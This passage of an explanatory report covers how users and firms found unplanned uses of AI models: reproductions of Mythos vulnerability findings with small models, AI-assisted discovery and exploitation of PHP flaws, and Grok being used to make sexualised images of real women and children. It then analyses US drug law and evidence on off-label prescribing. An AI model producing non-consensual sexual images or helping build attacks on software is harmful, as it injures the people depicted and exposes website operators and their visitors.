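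One of the companies was AISLE, founded by Stanislav Fort. His *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how the company isolated the code behind flaws that Anthropic had publicised and showed it to eight models. All eight spotted the first flaw, a 17-year-old mistake in the FreeBSD operating system. One of them was gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI had released eight months earlier and that cost 11 cents per million tokens to run. The second flaw, a 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD, was much subtler. Only gpt-oss-120b, the larger model in the same family, fully explained it, and one other model partly explained it.

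The other company, Vidoc Security, used the coding scaffold OpenCode with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports mixed results. Opus reproduced the OpenBSD finding in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. Both models found a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, in all three runs. In another library, wolfSSL, both found the relevant code but misidentified the rule it broke. Scanning a file cost less than $30.

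These results support only limited conclusions. An operating system contains an enormous amount of code, so much of the work of finding a flaw is working out where to look, and AISLE had already done that for the models. It also gave them hints. The prompt for the OpenBSD flaw directed them to the operations that contained the mistake.

False alarms were the other problem. After Fort published the results, a reader gave gpt-oss-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models on the repaired code three times each. Only gpt-oss-120b classified it as safe every time, and three of the others got it wrong in every run. All six had found the real flaw every time, but a model that labels nearly all code dangerous would also do that. Fort acknowledges that such a tool would flood the volunteers who maintain free software with useless reports, and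 says that reports like these ended the curl project's scheme for paying people who found flaws.

The security company Semgrep ran a harder version of the test, giving several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files containing the two flaws and telling them to find vulnerabilities. None identified either flaw correctly, and most still failed when Semgrep pointed them to the right function. This is hard to reconcile with Vidoc's three successes out of three with Opus, unless the scaffold and instructions explain the difference. AISLE later reported finding the FreeBSD flaw again with cheap models, after its own software had narrowed the search. It did not report finding the OpenBSD flaw again.

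Everyone in this argument has a commercial interest in it. AISLE and Vidoc sell security services, and Fort concludes that the advantage lies in the system around the model, which is what AISLE sells. Semgrep sells code-scanning software, and Anthropic benefits if people think Mythos is exceptional. AISLE published its prompts and the models' answers, so others can check them. The answers are convincing evidence that small released models can recognise some serious flaws when an expert shows them where to look, but not that a beginner could have found those flaws. AISLE didn't test whether the models could turn the flaws into working attacks.

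Before release, OpenAI tested a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss and found it weaker at hacking than o3. Fort's results don't contradict this, because recognising a flaw in a short extract is only part of an attack. But if that part turned out to matter, OpenAI could no longer withdraw the models.

### The PHP repairs

In October 2026, AI-assisted discovery of software flaws caused trouble on a much larger scale. On 21 October, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, rushed out repairs for two critical flaws that AI had helped to find, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026). The flaws could let an outsider take control of a web server without a password.

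An outside security audit had reported one of the flaws in 2024, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). OpenAI's statement that advanced AI found the problem before attackers did may still be true of the danger as a whole. PHP's small security team couldn't agree on a repair. Some options might have broken existing websites, and others would have required changes to many add-ons written by other people. Nobody knew of a way to use the flaw to take over a server, so the work stopped and started for months. Serious concern began only in August 2026, after the review by AI companies.

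*PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that AI then helped researchers turn the flaws into working attacks and helped defenders test the repairs. This seems to have been the more important contribution for the flaw that PHP's maintainers already knew about. They could put off an awkward repair while the danger was theoretical, but not after someone had demonstrated an attack.

The disclosure went badly. PHP's maintainers rushed to publish information earlier than planned, and Popular AI warned that AI might make unpatched servers easier to attack. Government agencies, media organisations and companies took services offline, and Greig counts hundreds of websites taken down on the day of the release.

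It is less clear how much damage attackers did. Popular AI points out that most of the downtime was a precaution, so it doesn't show that anyone had broken into those sites. On 22 October it still described the incident as a live security problem. By 4 November, the headline on Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) described the exploit as ravaging servers. A month later, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the whole response had been an overreaction.

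The repair mostly burdened people who had taken no part in the AI companies' review. Website operators had to interrupt their work, and their visitors lost access. PHP's maintainers had to rush to complete work they had failed to finish in two years. The PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports them, called its own delay a structural failure and asked the companies that run on PHP to pay for better security (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*).

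The same operators also benefited, because they could fix a flaw that criminals might have found first. Blaming the auditors for looking would be unreasonable. But a company that lets thousands of people search for flaws cheaply also creates work for whoever has to fix them, and nothing obliges it to help. OpenAI had warned well beforehand that its coming models might be able to help with attacks on unknown flaws, so it couldn't call the ability a surprise.

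### Sexualised images made with Grok

Some harmful uses relied on abilities that users hardly had to discover. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and people can prompt it publicly on the social network X. In late December 2025, X made it easy to have Grok alter photographs that other people had posted. Within days, users were using it to make sexualised pictures of real women without their consent. Some pictures showed children.

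On 12 January 2026 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into whether X had met its legal duties to protect people from illegal content. X first limited image creation through Grok to paying subscribers, then said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

A simple test is enough to show a developer that a photo-editing tool can change what people are wearing. xAI had also offered a setting for sexual imagery since the previous summer. Users supplied the intention and a short request, while xAI and X supplied nearly everything else, including an audience. The people in the photographs had not agreed to any of it and could have prevented it only by keeping their pictures off the internet.

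### How far the cases can be trusted as a guide

The finders contributed very different things, and the costs fell in different places:

| Case | What the finders added | Who gained | Who bore a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 arithmetic | A request for worked steps | Users in general | Nobody known |
| GPT-4 and diagnosis | A new division of work | Doctors in the trial | Nobody known |
| o3 and Linux | Well-chosen code, 100 runs and expert reading | Linux users | Heelan, in time spent on false alarms |
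| Repeating the Mythos findings | Isolated code and hints | Security firms and perhaps defenders | Software maintainers, if false alarms reach them |
| PHP flaws | A review of widely used code | Sites that installed the repairs in time | Site operators, visitors and PHP's maintainers |
| Grok images | A short request | The users who wanted the images | The people pictured |

The most obvious injury came from the use that required the least skill. In the Linux case, an expert had to pick the material and recognise a good answer among dozens of bad ones, which limits how many people could repeat it, whereas anyone with an account could repeat what the Grok users did. Developers deciding what to test first should therefore consider how easily an ordinary user could get a harmful result, as well as how impressive the result would be. However, an expert can build a scaffold once and give it to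 everybody else, so the need for skill limits misuse less than it seems to.

Six cases can't show how often such discoveries happen. If Heelan had found nothing new in his 200 runs, his blog post would probably have drawn much less attention, and other researchers may have done thousands of runs and found nothing to report. Lin warns against treating striking demonstrations as proof that a model can do something reliably, and recommends testing whether the result holds after small changes to the set-up. Of the results here, only the doctors' came from a controlled trial designed to answer that kind of question.

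Some harms are also easier to see than others. The Grok images appeared in public and showed real people, and a regulator responded, but a fraudster who finds a profitable new use for a model has good reason to keep it secret. Small, useful discoveries leave little trace too, because a piano tuner who gets a good diagnosis from a model will fix the piano and have little reason to report it. The cases that reach the news therefore probably overrepresent dramatic successes and visible injuries relative to the ordinary uses that make up most of what people do with a model.

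The six cases also aren't all discoveries in the same sense. GPT-3's arithmetic and the doctors' new way of working fit the description well, and so does Heelan's flaw, although OpenAI had tested for something similar. AISLE and Vidoc started from answers that Anthropic had already published. In the PHP case, the flaws and attacks were more novel than the models' ability to find such things. The Grok users misused an ability that xAI was advertising, so xAI shouldn't be excused on the grounds that the ability was unforeseen.

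Better evidence would have to come from records of how people use models, including their failures. The companies that run hosted models have such records, or could keep them, but no one has them for open-weight models.

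## How drug law divides responsibility for unapproved uses

Drug makers must keep records of a kind that AI companies keep only by choice. If the maker of a prescription drug learns that a patient in the United States fell ill after taking it, the maker must review the case, even if the doctor prescribed the drug for a use the FDA never approved. This is one of several duties that American law divides among the regulator, the maker and the doctor.

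A prescription from 2007 involved all three. On 5 September, a pregnant woman, called J.H. in the court papers, went into hospital because she seemed likely to give birth too early. Her doctors gave her terbutaline, an asthma drug that relaxes the muscle around the airways, hoping it would also relax her womb. She took it every six hours, went home with more after three weeks, and had twins on 9 October. The twins seemed healthy until a check-up at age three, and before they were five a neurologist had diagnosed both with autism. Their father sued on their behalf, claiming that terbutaline had damaged their brains before birth.

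These facts come from the California Supreme Court's *T.H. v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corporation* (2017). The judges took the family's allegations as true in order to decide whether the law gave them a claim, so the judgment is not evidence that terbutaline causes autism.

### The approval and the prescription

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company must tell the FDA what the drug is for and show, through clinical trials, that it is safe and effective for each use. The FDA also approves the label, which in drug law means the full printed information for doctors, including doses, uses and warnings. The FDA approved terbutaline for asthma in 1974.

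Two years later a Swedish doctor with ties to the company that had developed terbutaline published a small study suggesting that the drug could delay labour. Many doctors began prescribing it for this, though no manufacturer ever asked the FDA to approve the new use. An American team tried to repeat the result in 1982 and found that terbutaline did no better than a placebo. Yet by 2001 nearly half of all terbutaline prescriptions were for delaying labour.

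J.H.'s doctors did not need permission to write another off-label prescription. The FDA decides which drugs companies may sell and for what uses, but it generally leaves the practice of medicine to doctors and the states that license them. The Supreme Court endorsed this arrangement in *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001). Surgeons had put bone screws into patients' spines, although the FDA had cleared the screws only for arms and legs. Injured patients sued a consultant who they said had deceived the FDA to get that clearance. The Court rejected their claims because policing fraud on the FDA is the agency's job. It also worried that such lawsuits could discourage companies from seeking approval for devices with useful off-label uses. In passing, it called off-label use an "accepted and necessary" consequence of regulating products without interfering in medicine.

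*Buckman* was about medical devices, but courts have applied its reasoning to drugs. Congress can still forbid a particular unapproved use, as it has with human growth hormone, but it rarely does.

### Why intended use matters so much

The company that made terbutaline had much less freedom than the doctors. It could not safely send salespeople round the maternity wards to recommend the drug. Yet the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act contains no express ban on promoting a drug for unapproved uses. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, in *United States v. Caronia* (2012), explains how the government gets to one:

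1. It is a crime to ship a "misbranded" drug across state lines.
2. A drug is misbranded if its label lacks adequate directions for use.
3. Directions are adequate only if they cover the purposes for which the drug is intended.
4. The approved label has no directions for an unapproved use, and the maker can't add a new use without the FDA's approval.
5. A maker that intends an unapproved use is therefore shipping a misbranded drug.

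Intent to defraud can turn the offence from a misdemeanour into a felony, with up to three years in prison.

The argument depends on the third step, and therefore on how a court decides what a company intends. Under 21 CFR 201.128, the test is "objective intent". A court judges this by what the company and its representatives say, what the product is made of, and the circumstances in which they sell it, so it doesn't have to guess what the directors privately hoped.

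The same test also decides whether something is a drug. Debra Ann Livingston, the dissenting judge in *Caronia*, gives the example of turpentine, which a hardware shop can generally sell freely, but not in bottles labelled "Hamlin's Wizard Oil" with a promise to heal any sore. Sellers can also reveal their intent without making any claim. In its explanation of the current rule, published in the Federal Register (2021), the FDA cites a prosecution of people who sold balloons of laughing gas in the car park at a rock concert. The sellers used no labels or advertisements, and the court observed that buyers could tell all they needed to know from the setting. Other cases have depended on product names that resembled those of illegal drugs, or on a seller's habit of buying in bulk and repacking into small plastic bags. If only advertising counted, the FDA argues, a company could sell the active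 ingredient of Viagra and escape the law by printing "for research only" on the packet.

It is harder to decide how to treat a company that merely knows how doctors use its drug. For decades the regulation required a maker who knew of another use to provide labelling for it. Taken literally, this would have made every shipment of terbutaline a crime because of the makers' knowledge alone. They could hardly fail to notice that half of their prescriptions were for early labour, but they couldn't label the drug for that use without approval. The judges in *Caronia* raised the same difficulty when they asked whether a company would be guilty if it filled an order from a doctor who mentioned an off-label purpose, but innocent if the doctor didn't mention it.

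The FDA proposed to delete the sentence in 2015. It issued a different version in January 2017, postponed it after drug companies objected, and settled the wording in August 2021. Under the amended rule, a company is not considered to intend an unapproved use of an approved drug "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that doctors prescribe it for that use. FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* (2021) describes the old sentence as problematic because it seemed to make a manufacturer responsible for an unapproved use merely because it knew of that use.

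Some industry lawyers were dissatisfied with the rule. Sidley's *Four Ways FDA's New Intended Use Regulations Affect Drug and Medical Device Companies* (2021) objects that a company's knowledge of an unapproved use still counts when combined with other evidence, and that a test which once rested mainly on the company's claims now rests on an unexplained idea of relevance. The FDA replies that it has considered all relevant evidence for decades, and it cites many cases in support. It seems to be right about the history, but companies still can't tell from the rule how much other evidence, added to knowledge, amounts to intent. Sales figures showing that obstetricians buy an asthma drug are evidently not enough. A bonus for staff who sell it to maternity hospitals probably would be, but many cases fall between these two.

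### Neurontin

In the best-known prosecution of this kind, the company's intent was not in much doubt. The FDA approved Neurontin in December 1993, only as an add-on treatment for epilepsy. According to the Department of Justice's *Warner-Lambert to Pay $430 Million* (2004), the drug's maker, Warner-Lambert, promoted it through its Parke-Davis division for bipolar disorder, various kinds of pain, migraine, attention deficit disorder and other conditions. The company also promoted Neurontin as a sole treatment for epilepsy, a use the FDA had specifically rejected, and kept recommending it for bipolar disorder after a study in which a placebo worked as well or better.

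The company paid doctors to attend "consultants meetings", some of them in Hawaii or at the 1996 Olympics in Atlanta, where they did little consulting and heard about unapproved uses. It paid other doctors to let a sales representative sit in on patient visits and suggest treatments. At one supposedly independent educational event, it planted people in the audience to ask questions meant to highlight the drug's benefits. Sales to the Department of Veterans Affairs rose from $287,000 in 1994 to $43.2 million in 2002, though the Department of Justice attributes only part of the increase to the illegal marketing.

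Neurontin's patent was due to expire soon, and the company was developing a successor. It feared that if the FDA approved Neurontin for anything besides epilepsy, cheap generic copies would compete with the successor for those patients too. The patent system therefore gave the company a reason not to seek approval for new uses, and doctors' freedom to prescribe off label let it sell into those markets without paying for the trials.

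The government learned of this from David Franklin, who had worked for the company as a "medical liaison", one of a group who often posed as scientific experts when they talked to doctors. In 1996 he sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep a share of the money recovered. *Health Law* (2006), an article in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, explains that the Act covers anyone who knowingly causes someone else to submit a false claim. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, generally pays for an off-label prescription only if one of a few standard reference works supports the use. Franklin argued that the company was answerable for bills that pharmacies sent to Medicaid, because its sales talk had caused doctors to write prescriptions that Medicaid did not cover. In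 June 2001 the federal court in Massachusetts allowed the case to proceed in *U.S. ex rel. Franklin v. Parke-Davis* (2001).

Warner-Lambert, which Pfizer had bought in the meantime, settled in 2004. It pleaded guilty to misbranding Neurontin and to shipping an unapproved new drug, and paid the following sums:

| Payment | Amount (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| Criminal fine | 240.0 |
| Federal share of Medicaid's losses | 83.6 |
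| States' share of Medicaid's losses | 68.4 |
| Harm to consumers, and a programme to correct the effects of the marketing | 38.0 |

Franklin received about $24.6 million of the civil recovery. Douglas Hallward-Driemeier, quoted in Ropes & Gray's *In Law360, Partners Discuss Anniversary of David Franklin v. Parke-Davis* (2024), thinks the result strongly encouraged other whistleblowers to come forward and lawyers to take their cases. The sums grew, and in 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion over fraud allegations and a failure to report safety data.

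More than 90% of the money paid in the Neurontin case went toward a fine or to public insurers. A patient who took the drug for bipolar disorder and got worse would have had to bring their own claim. The False Claims Act is powerful mainly because the American government pays for so many prescriptions, and it would have been of little use against a company whose customers all paid for themselves.

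### How far the ban on promotion reaches

Warner-Lambert made false claims to doctors. A company that tells doctors the truth about an unapproved use has a better defence, because the First Amendment protects commercial speech.

Alfred Caronia sold Xyrem, a powerful sedative the FDA had approved for certain patients with narcolepsy, a sleep disorder. In October 2005 a doctor secretly working with federal investigators recorded him recommending it for fibromyalgia and agreeing that it could be used for chronic pain. A jury convicted Caronia of conspiring to introduce a misbranded drug. He got a year's probation and 100 hours of community service, and appealed.

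Two of the three appeal judges overturned the conviction. The prosecution argued that the offence was shipping a drug without adequate directions, and that Caronia's words were only evidence of how his employer intended Xyrem to be used. The majority disagreed because the trial record showed that prosecutors had mentioned the off-label promotion more than 40 times in their closing speeches and had never described it to the jury as evidence of intent. The majority concluded that Caronia had in effect been convicted for what he said, so it tested the restriction as a limit on speech.

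The usual test protects commercial speech only if it is truthful and concerns something lawful. To restrict such speech, the government must show that the restriction directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. The judges accepted that protecting patients from unsafe drugs is a substantial interest. But doctors could lawfully prescribe Xyrem for fibromyalgia, and academics could lawfully recommend it, so barring only the manufacturer from promoting that use seemed a poor way to protect patients. The government could instead require disclaimers, cap off-label prescriptions, or forbid a particularly dangerous use.

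Judge Livingston thought the majority had put the whole system of drug approval at risk. She argued that courts have always let prosecutors use a defendant's words to prove intent, and she couldn't see how any such prosecution would survive the majority's reasoning. Her worry is reasonable because a company that is allowed to promote a drug for every use once one is approved has much less reason to test the others. The majority answered that the government can regulate the use itself, but that would require Congress to interfere with doctors, which it has rarely been willing to do.

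The decision covers only truthful promotion of lawful uses of approved drugs, and it binds federal courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. The majority assumed without deciding that prosecutors may still use promotion as evidence of intent. The jury never had to decide whether Caronia's pitch was misleading, because the government did not pursue the point. He had told the doctor that Xyrem was "a very safe drug", even though its label carried the FDA's most serious kind of warning. The First Amendment would not have stopped a prosecutor from basing the case on that statement.

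The FDA has tried to define a safe way for companies to tell doctors about research on unapproved uses. Its latest attempt, *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers* (2025), follows versions from 2009, 2014 and 2023. It covers reprints of journal articles, clinical practice guidelines, reference books and digital resources for doctors, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Communication of Scientific Information* (2025). Companies may also give their own presentations. Duane Morris (2025), a law firm, advises companies to train the staff who give them, provide copies of the publications they draw on, identify what the company wrote, and avoid contradicting the publications about safety or effectiveness.

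In return, the FDA does not intend to treat such a communication "standing alone" as evidence of a new intended use, according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on off-label communications* (2025). On these terms, a maker of terbutaline could have sent obstetricians the 1976 Swedish study, though leaving out the 1982 one would have been misleading. The assurance is enforcement policy and does not change the Act. The FDA published the guidance in January 2025 but marked it as not yet for implementation, because the White House budget office still had to approve the paperwork it would require of companies.

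### What the doctor owes the patient

None of this compensates an injured patient. J.H.'s children could seek compensation mainly from the doctors who chose the drug and the companies responsible for it.

A doctor is liable for malpractice if the treatment fell below the standard of a reasonably careful doctor in the same field and that failure injured the patient. Prescribing off label doesn't by itself breach that standard, and the standard may require it. Courts treat the label as evidence of good practice, but the weight they give it varies by state. Each side normally calls medical experts to testify about what a careful doctor would have done.

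In 2007 an expert for the family could have cited strong evidence against the treatment. In the 1990s the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists had sent its more than 40,000 members a bulletin warning that prolonged treatment to delay labour had no proven benefit and well-documented risks. In 1997 an FDA official had written to doctors endorsing that warning. The defence would have pointed out that many other doctors were still prescribing terbutaline in the same way. The main dispute in off-label cases is often this conflict between the published evidence and what doctors do in practice.

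The doctor must also obtain informed consent by telling the patient about the important risks and the alternatives. American courts have generally not required doctors to mention that a use is unapproved. In *Klein v. Biscup* (1996), for instance, an Ohio appeals court held that a surgeon didn't have to tell a patient about the regulatory status of the screws he put in her spine. The argument for this view is that the patient needs to know how a treatment could affect her body, and approval is only a matter of paperwork. Many approved labels are also out of date. The argument against it is that a patient who isn't told may reasonably but wrongly assume that the FDA has checked the treatment for her purpose.

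### The maker's duty to warn

Under the learned intermediary rule, a drug maker that adequately warns the doctor normally doesn't have to warn the patient too, and can leave that to the doctor. The reasoning is that patients can get a prescription drug only through a doctor, who knows both the medicine and the patient and can judge which of the many risks on the label matter for that patient. Courts in some states make exceptions where the doctor plays little part, as in mass vaccination.

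The rule protects a maker only if its warning was adequate. In California, the warning must cover risks the maker knew or reasonably should have known about, but not speculative or trivial ones. This duty applies even when the drug is used off-label. The labeling regulation requires a maker to add a warning as soon as reasonable evidence links a drug to a serious hazard, even without proof that the drug caused it.

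A maker's knowledge of an unapproved use therefore has different effects in the two branches of the law. A company that merely knows obstetricians are prescribing its asthma drug has not committed the crime of misbranding it. But if the company also learns, or should have learned, that the drug may harm unborn children, it has to warn about that risk. It still may not advertise the drug for the new use.

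The patient still has to prove that a better warning would have made a difference, which can be difficult if the doctor already knew the risk or never read the label. The California Supreme Court made this somewhat easier in *Himes v. Somatics* (2024). A patient in California can prove this by showing that the doctor would have passed on a stronger warning and that a sensible patient would then have refused the treatment, even if the doctor still recommended it.

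### Whose label was it?

The case brought by J.H.'s children was also harder because the pills she took were generic copies made by two other companies. Federal law requires a generic to carry the same label as the brand-name drug, and only the brand-name maker may strengthen a warning without first getting the FDA's approval. In *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court held that patients can't sue generic makers in state courts for inadequate warnings, since those makers can't change their labels.

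The twins therefore sued Novartis, which had sold terbutaline under the brand name Brethine. Novartis had not made the pills, and it had sold its rights in Brethine to a subsidiary of aaiPharma in December 2001, nearly six years before J.H. went into hospital. It argued that either of these facts meant it owed the family nothing.

All seven judges of the California Supreme Court rejected the first argument. Novartis had written the label, and it knew that generic makers would have to copy it word for word and that pharmacists would often dispense the generic. It could therefore foresee that a careless omission would mislead doctors whichever pill the patient received. The judges also reasoned that liability to all patients would give brand-name makers a reason to keep their labels up to date. They have little commercial reason to do so once generic versions exist, because about 94% of a drug's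 prescriptions then go to the generics.

Novartis argued that it would be insuring an entire market while earning only a fraction of the revenue. The judges answered that it would pay only for faults in its own label, and that patent law had already rewarded it with a monopoly. They added that complying would cost the company nothing extra, since federal law already required an accurate label. That is true, but the duty could still make honest mistakes more expensive, because a jury that has seen an injured child may find it obvious that the maker should have spotted the danger. About half of the studies in the family's complaint dated from after Novartis had sold off the drug, and the judges, who recognised this risk, told trial courts to keep such evidence from distorting a jury's view.

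Novartis also predicted that makers would clutter their labels with remote risks, withdraw old drugs or develop fewer new ones. A lower California court had imposed the same duty in 2008, but Novartis could not point to any sign of these effects in the nine years since. This evidence is useful but not very strong, because one state's rule may have little influence on a company that sells nationwide.

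The court split four to three on the sale of the drug. According to At the Lectern's *4-3 drug liability opinion might be a rehearing candidate* (2017), the majority included a temporary judge chosen at random. The majority held that selling the rights did not automatically end Novartis's liability for omissions made while it controlled the label. Otherwise a company that discovered a risk would do better to sell the drug quickly than to add a warning that would lower the drug's price. A buyer may also trust the label it inherits, or have the same commercial reason to leave it unchanged. In this case, nearly half of the drug's sales depended on the use that the warning would have discouraged.

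The dissenters objected that the majority assumed buyers would neglect their own legal duties and refused to say how many years must pass before the link becomes too remote. No other American court had gone so far. The majority treated the passage of time as a question of causation, to be argued later, and noted that a seller can require the buyer to cover future claims. It decided only that Novartis owed a duty. The family still had to prove that Novartis had been careless, that J.H.'s doctor had relied on the label, and that the drug had caused the injuries.

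Most courts elsewhere had ruled the other way even on the point the California judges agreed on, usually because they held that a company answers only for products it made. West Virginia's highest court did the same in 2018. That year Massachusetts took a middle position, allowing such claims only against brand-name makers that had been reckless.

### Reports of harm and orders to warn

A drug maker can't warn about harm it never hears of. 21 CFR 314.80 requires it to promptly review all the information it receives about adverse events in patients who took its drug, from any source. If an event is both serious and missing from the label, the maker must report it to the FDA within 15 days. It includes other events in periodic reports. These duties cover off-label use and apply whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused the event. Doctors and patients can report events too, but federal law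 generally doesn't require them to.

The reporting system works best when the harm is sudden and unusual. If a patient collapses an hour after an injection, someone will probably report it. A specialist diagnosed J.H.'s twins with autism almost five years after she took the last tablet, and had no particular reason to ask about the drug. Autism also has many other possible explanations. Only a study comparing large numbers of exposed and unexposed children could detect such a harm, and nobody automatically has to pay for one on a use that no company has applied to market.

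The FDA can also require a specific warning about an unapproved use if doctors commonly prescribe the drug for it and the use carries a serious risk. Such a warning does not approve the use. Until Congress strengthened its powers in 2007, the FDA mostly had to negotiate the wording of labels for drugs already on sale, and it can still be slow. It joined in the obstetricians' criticism of terbutaline in 1997 but took until February 2011 to require a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, against using the tablets for early labour.

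The majority in *T.H. v. Novartis* gives a similar example. In 1994 a federal appeals court held that the brand-name maker of an antihistamine was not liable for the death of a six-week-old baby who had taken the generic version. The FDA changed the label in 2000 to advise against giving the drug to children under two, and added a boxed warning in 2004. The majority suggests that liability would have produced a warning sooner. That may well be true, but one delay can't establish it. Both episodes show how heavily the FDA, which has some 11,000 drugs to monitor, relies on makers to act first.

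### Germany, France and China

In Germany, a drug's intended use determines whether an injured patient can get compensation without proving fault, while in the United States it mainly determines whether the maker has committed a crime. Section 84 of Germany's Medicinal Products Act makes the company that markets a drug strictly liable to seriously injured patients, up to a fixed limit, if the drug did more harm than medical science considers acceptable. But the harm must have occurred when the drug was used as intended, which ordinarily means in line with the information the company supplies. An off-label patient may therefore have to rely on ordinary negligence. A company can bring an unapproved use under section 84 by agreeing to treat it as intended, and the German authorities seek that agreement when they consider whether public insurance should pay for an off-label treatment.

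France tries to bring important off-label uses under official supervision for a limited time. Its medicines agency can issue a "compassionate prescription framework" for a drug already approved for another use, if patients lack a suitable alternative and the benefits probably outweigh the risks. The framework lasts up to three years and can be renewed. It sets out how doctors should use the drug and follow up their patients, and the company normally has to collect the resulting data. A framework for terbutaline would have required someone to record what happened to the babies. In 2021 these frameworks replaced an earlier version, which parliament had created after the scandal over Mediator, a diabetes drug that doctors widely prescribed for weight loss and that damaged patients' heart valves.

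China sets conditions that doctors must meet before prescribing a drug for an unapproved use. Article 29 of the Physicians Law, in force since 1 March 2022, allows a doctor to depart from a drug's instructions in special circumstances, such as when no effective or better treatment exists. Evidence-based medicine must support the use, and the patient must give explicit informed consent. Hospitals must set up a system to review whether their doctors' prescriptions are appropriate. Under such a law, J.H.'s doctors would have had to tell her that they were going beyond the instructions and find better support than a small 1976 study that later researchers had failed to repeat.

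## Benefits and harms of off-label prescribing

Conditions like those in France and China are worth imposing only if doctors who prescribe freely harm many patients or do them little good. This is hard to check, partly because doctors usually don't have to record what a prescription is for. Researchers have mostly relied on surveys, a few unusually detailed sets of medical records and, for a small number of drugs, proper trials.

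### How common the practice is

Researchers still quote an estimate from 2001 that 21% of prescriptions in the United States were off-label. It comes from *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006). The paper used a survey in which 3,500 doctors reported what they had prescribed, and for which diagnosis, on two working days each quarter. It estimated that doctors prescribed 160 common drugs off-label about 150 million times that year, and that 73% of those prescriptions had little or no scientific support.

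According to Dartmouth Medical School's *Doctors Widely Prescribe Drugs For Uses Not Approved by the FDA* (2006), a use counted as supported if a standard reference work listed at least good evidence for it, from controlled trials or careful observation of patients. An unsupported use might therefore still work, but nobody had shown that it did. Gabapentin (Neurontin) had the highest share of off-label prescriptions, at 83%. About two-thirds of those prescriptions lacked good evidence, and many were for bipolar disorder and chronic pain, uses its maker had promoted illegally.

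Off-label prescribing has stronger evidence behind it in some fields. *Outcomes of off-label drug uses in hospitals* (Danés, Agustí and colleagues, 2014) cites research that found that guidelines or published studies supported most off-label uses of cancer drugs.

Children's doctors depend heavily on off-label drugs because companies run few trials in children, partly for ethical reasons. Researchers at Rutgers University studied about two billion visits by children to American doctors' offices between 2006 and 2015 and found that doctors ordered at least one off-label drug at about 19% of them. Among visits where doctors ordered any drug, the off-label share rose from 42% to 47% over the period, and for newborns it was 83%. According to Healio's *In ambulatory care, 75% of pediatric off-label drugs used for unapproved conditions* (2019), the drug was not approved for the child's condition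 in about three-quarters of the off-label visits, so the child's age or weight was often not the only reason the prescription was off-label.

*Off-label and unapproved pediatric drug utilization* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2024) pooled 45 studies of children in hospital and found that 46% of prescriptions were off-label. Rates in the individual studies ranged from about 10% to 87%, so the average is a poor guide to the rate at any one hospital.

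A high rate of off-label prescribing isn't necessarily dangerous. *Analysis of off-label drug use and its influencing factors in pediatric patients* (Ji, Wang and Wang, 2025) found that about 10% of 22,487 prescriptions for under-18s at an ear, nose and throat department in Beijing were off-label. Nearly two-thirds of the off-label records were for one remedy for sinusitis and bronchitis, which counted as off-label because its instructions don't cover patients under 18. Good evidence also supports some off-label uses. Daniel Horton, who led the Rutgers research, gives the example of doctors using drugs approved for vomiting caused by chemotherapy to treat children with stomach viruses.

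### Adverse events in Quebec

Particular off-label uses can cause severe harm. Healio's *Off-label drug use linked to adverse drug events* (2015) lists heart valve damage from the weight-loss combination fen-phen and prolonged seizures from tiagabine, an epilepsy drug. But individual cases can't show whether off-label prescribing is riskier in general.

*Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues, 2016) was the first large study of whether off-label prescribing is linked to more adverse drug events in adults. It used electronic records from primary care clinics in Quebec, where doctors had to record why they started and stopped each prescription. The records covered 46,021 patients and 151,305 new prescriptions from 2005 to 2009. Of the prescriptions, 17,847 (11.8%) were off-label, and four-fifths of those lacked strong scientific evidence.

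The researchers counted 3,484 adverse events that led a doctor to stop a drug. They compared rates per 10,000 person-months, where one person-month is one patient taking one drug for a month, and adjusted for recorded differences between the patients and drugs. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals, and the rate in the last row comes from MDedge's *Off-label prescriptions frequently cause adverse events*.

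| Kind of use | Adverse events per 10,000 person-months | Adjusted rate compared with approved use |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 12.5 | |
| All off-label | 19.7 | 44% higher (30% to 60% higher) |
| Off-label without strong evidence | 21.7 | 54% higher (37% to 72% higher) |
| Off-label with strong evidence | 13.2 | 10% higher (12% lower to 38% higher) |

The absolute difference between 19.7 and 12.5 is modest, at roughly one extra adverse event for every 1,400 months of treatment. Eguale and colleagues concluded that well-supported off-label use carried the same risk as approved use. That conclusion is slightly stronger than their figures support, since the range includes a risk 38% higher, but there was no clear sign of extra harm.

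These figures may overstate the danger, because doctors don't prescribe off-label at random. Suppose two patients have the same painful nerve condition. The first gets better on an approved drug. The second has bad kidneys, takes seven other medicines and has already tried two approved drugs without success, so her doctor tries something off-label. If she has a bad reaction, it counts against off-label prescribing in the data, although she might well have reacted badly to any drug. For this reason, Tobias Dreischulte, a research pharmacist quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events*, was not surprised by the findings. He points out that patients' vulnerability may be why companies left them out of the original trials.

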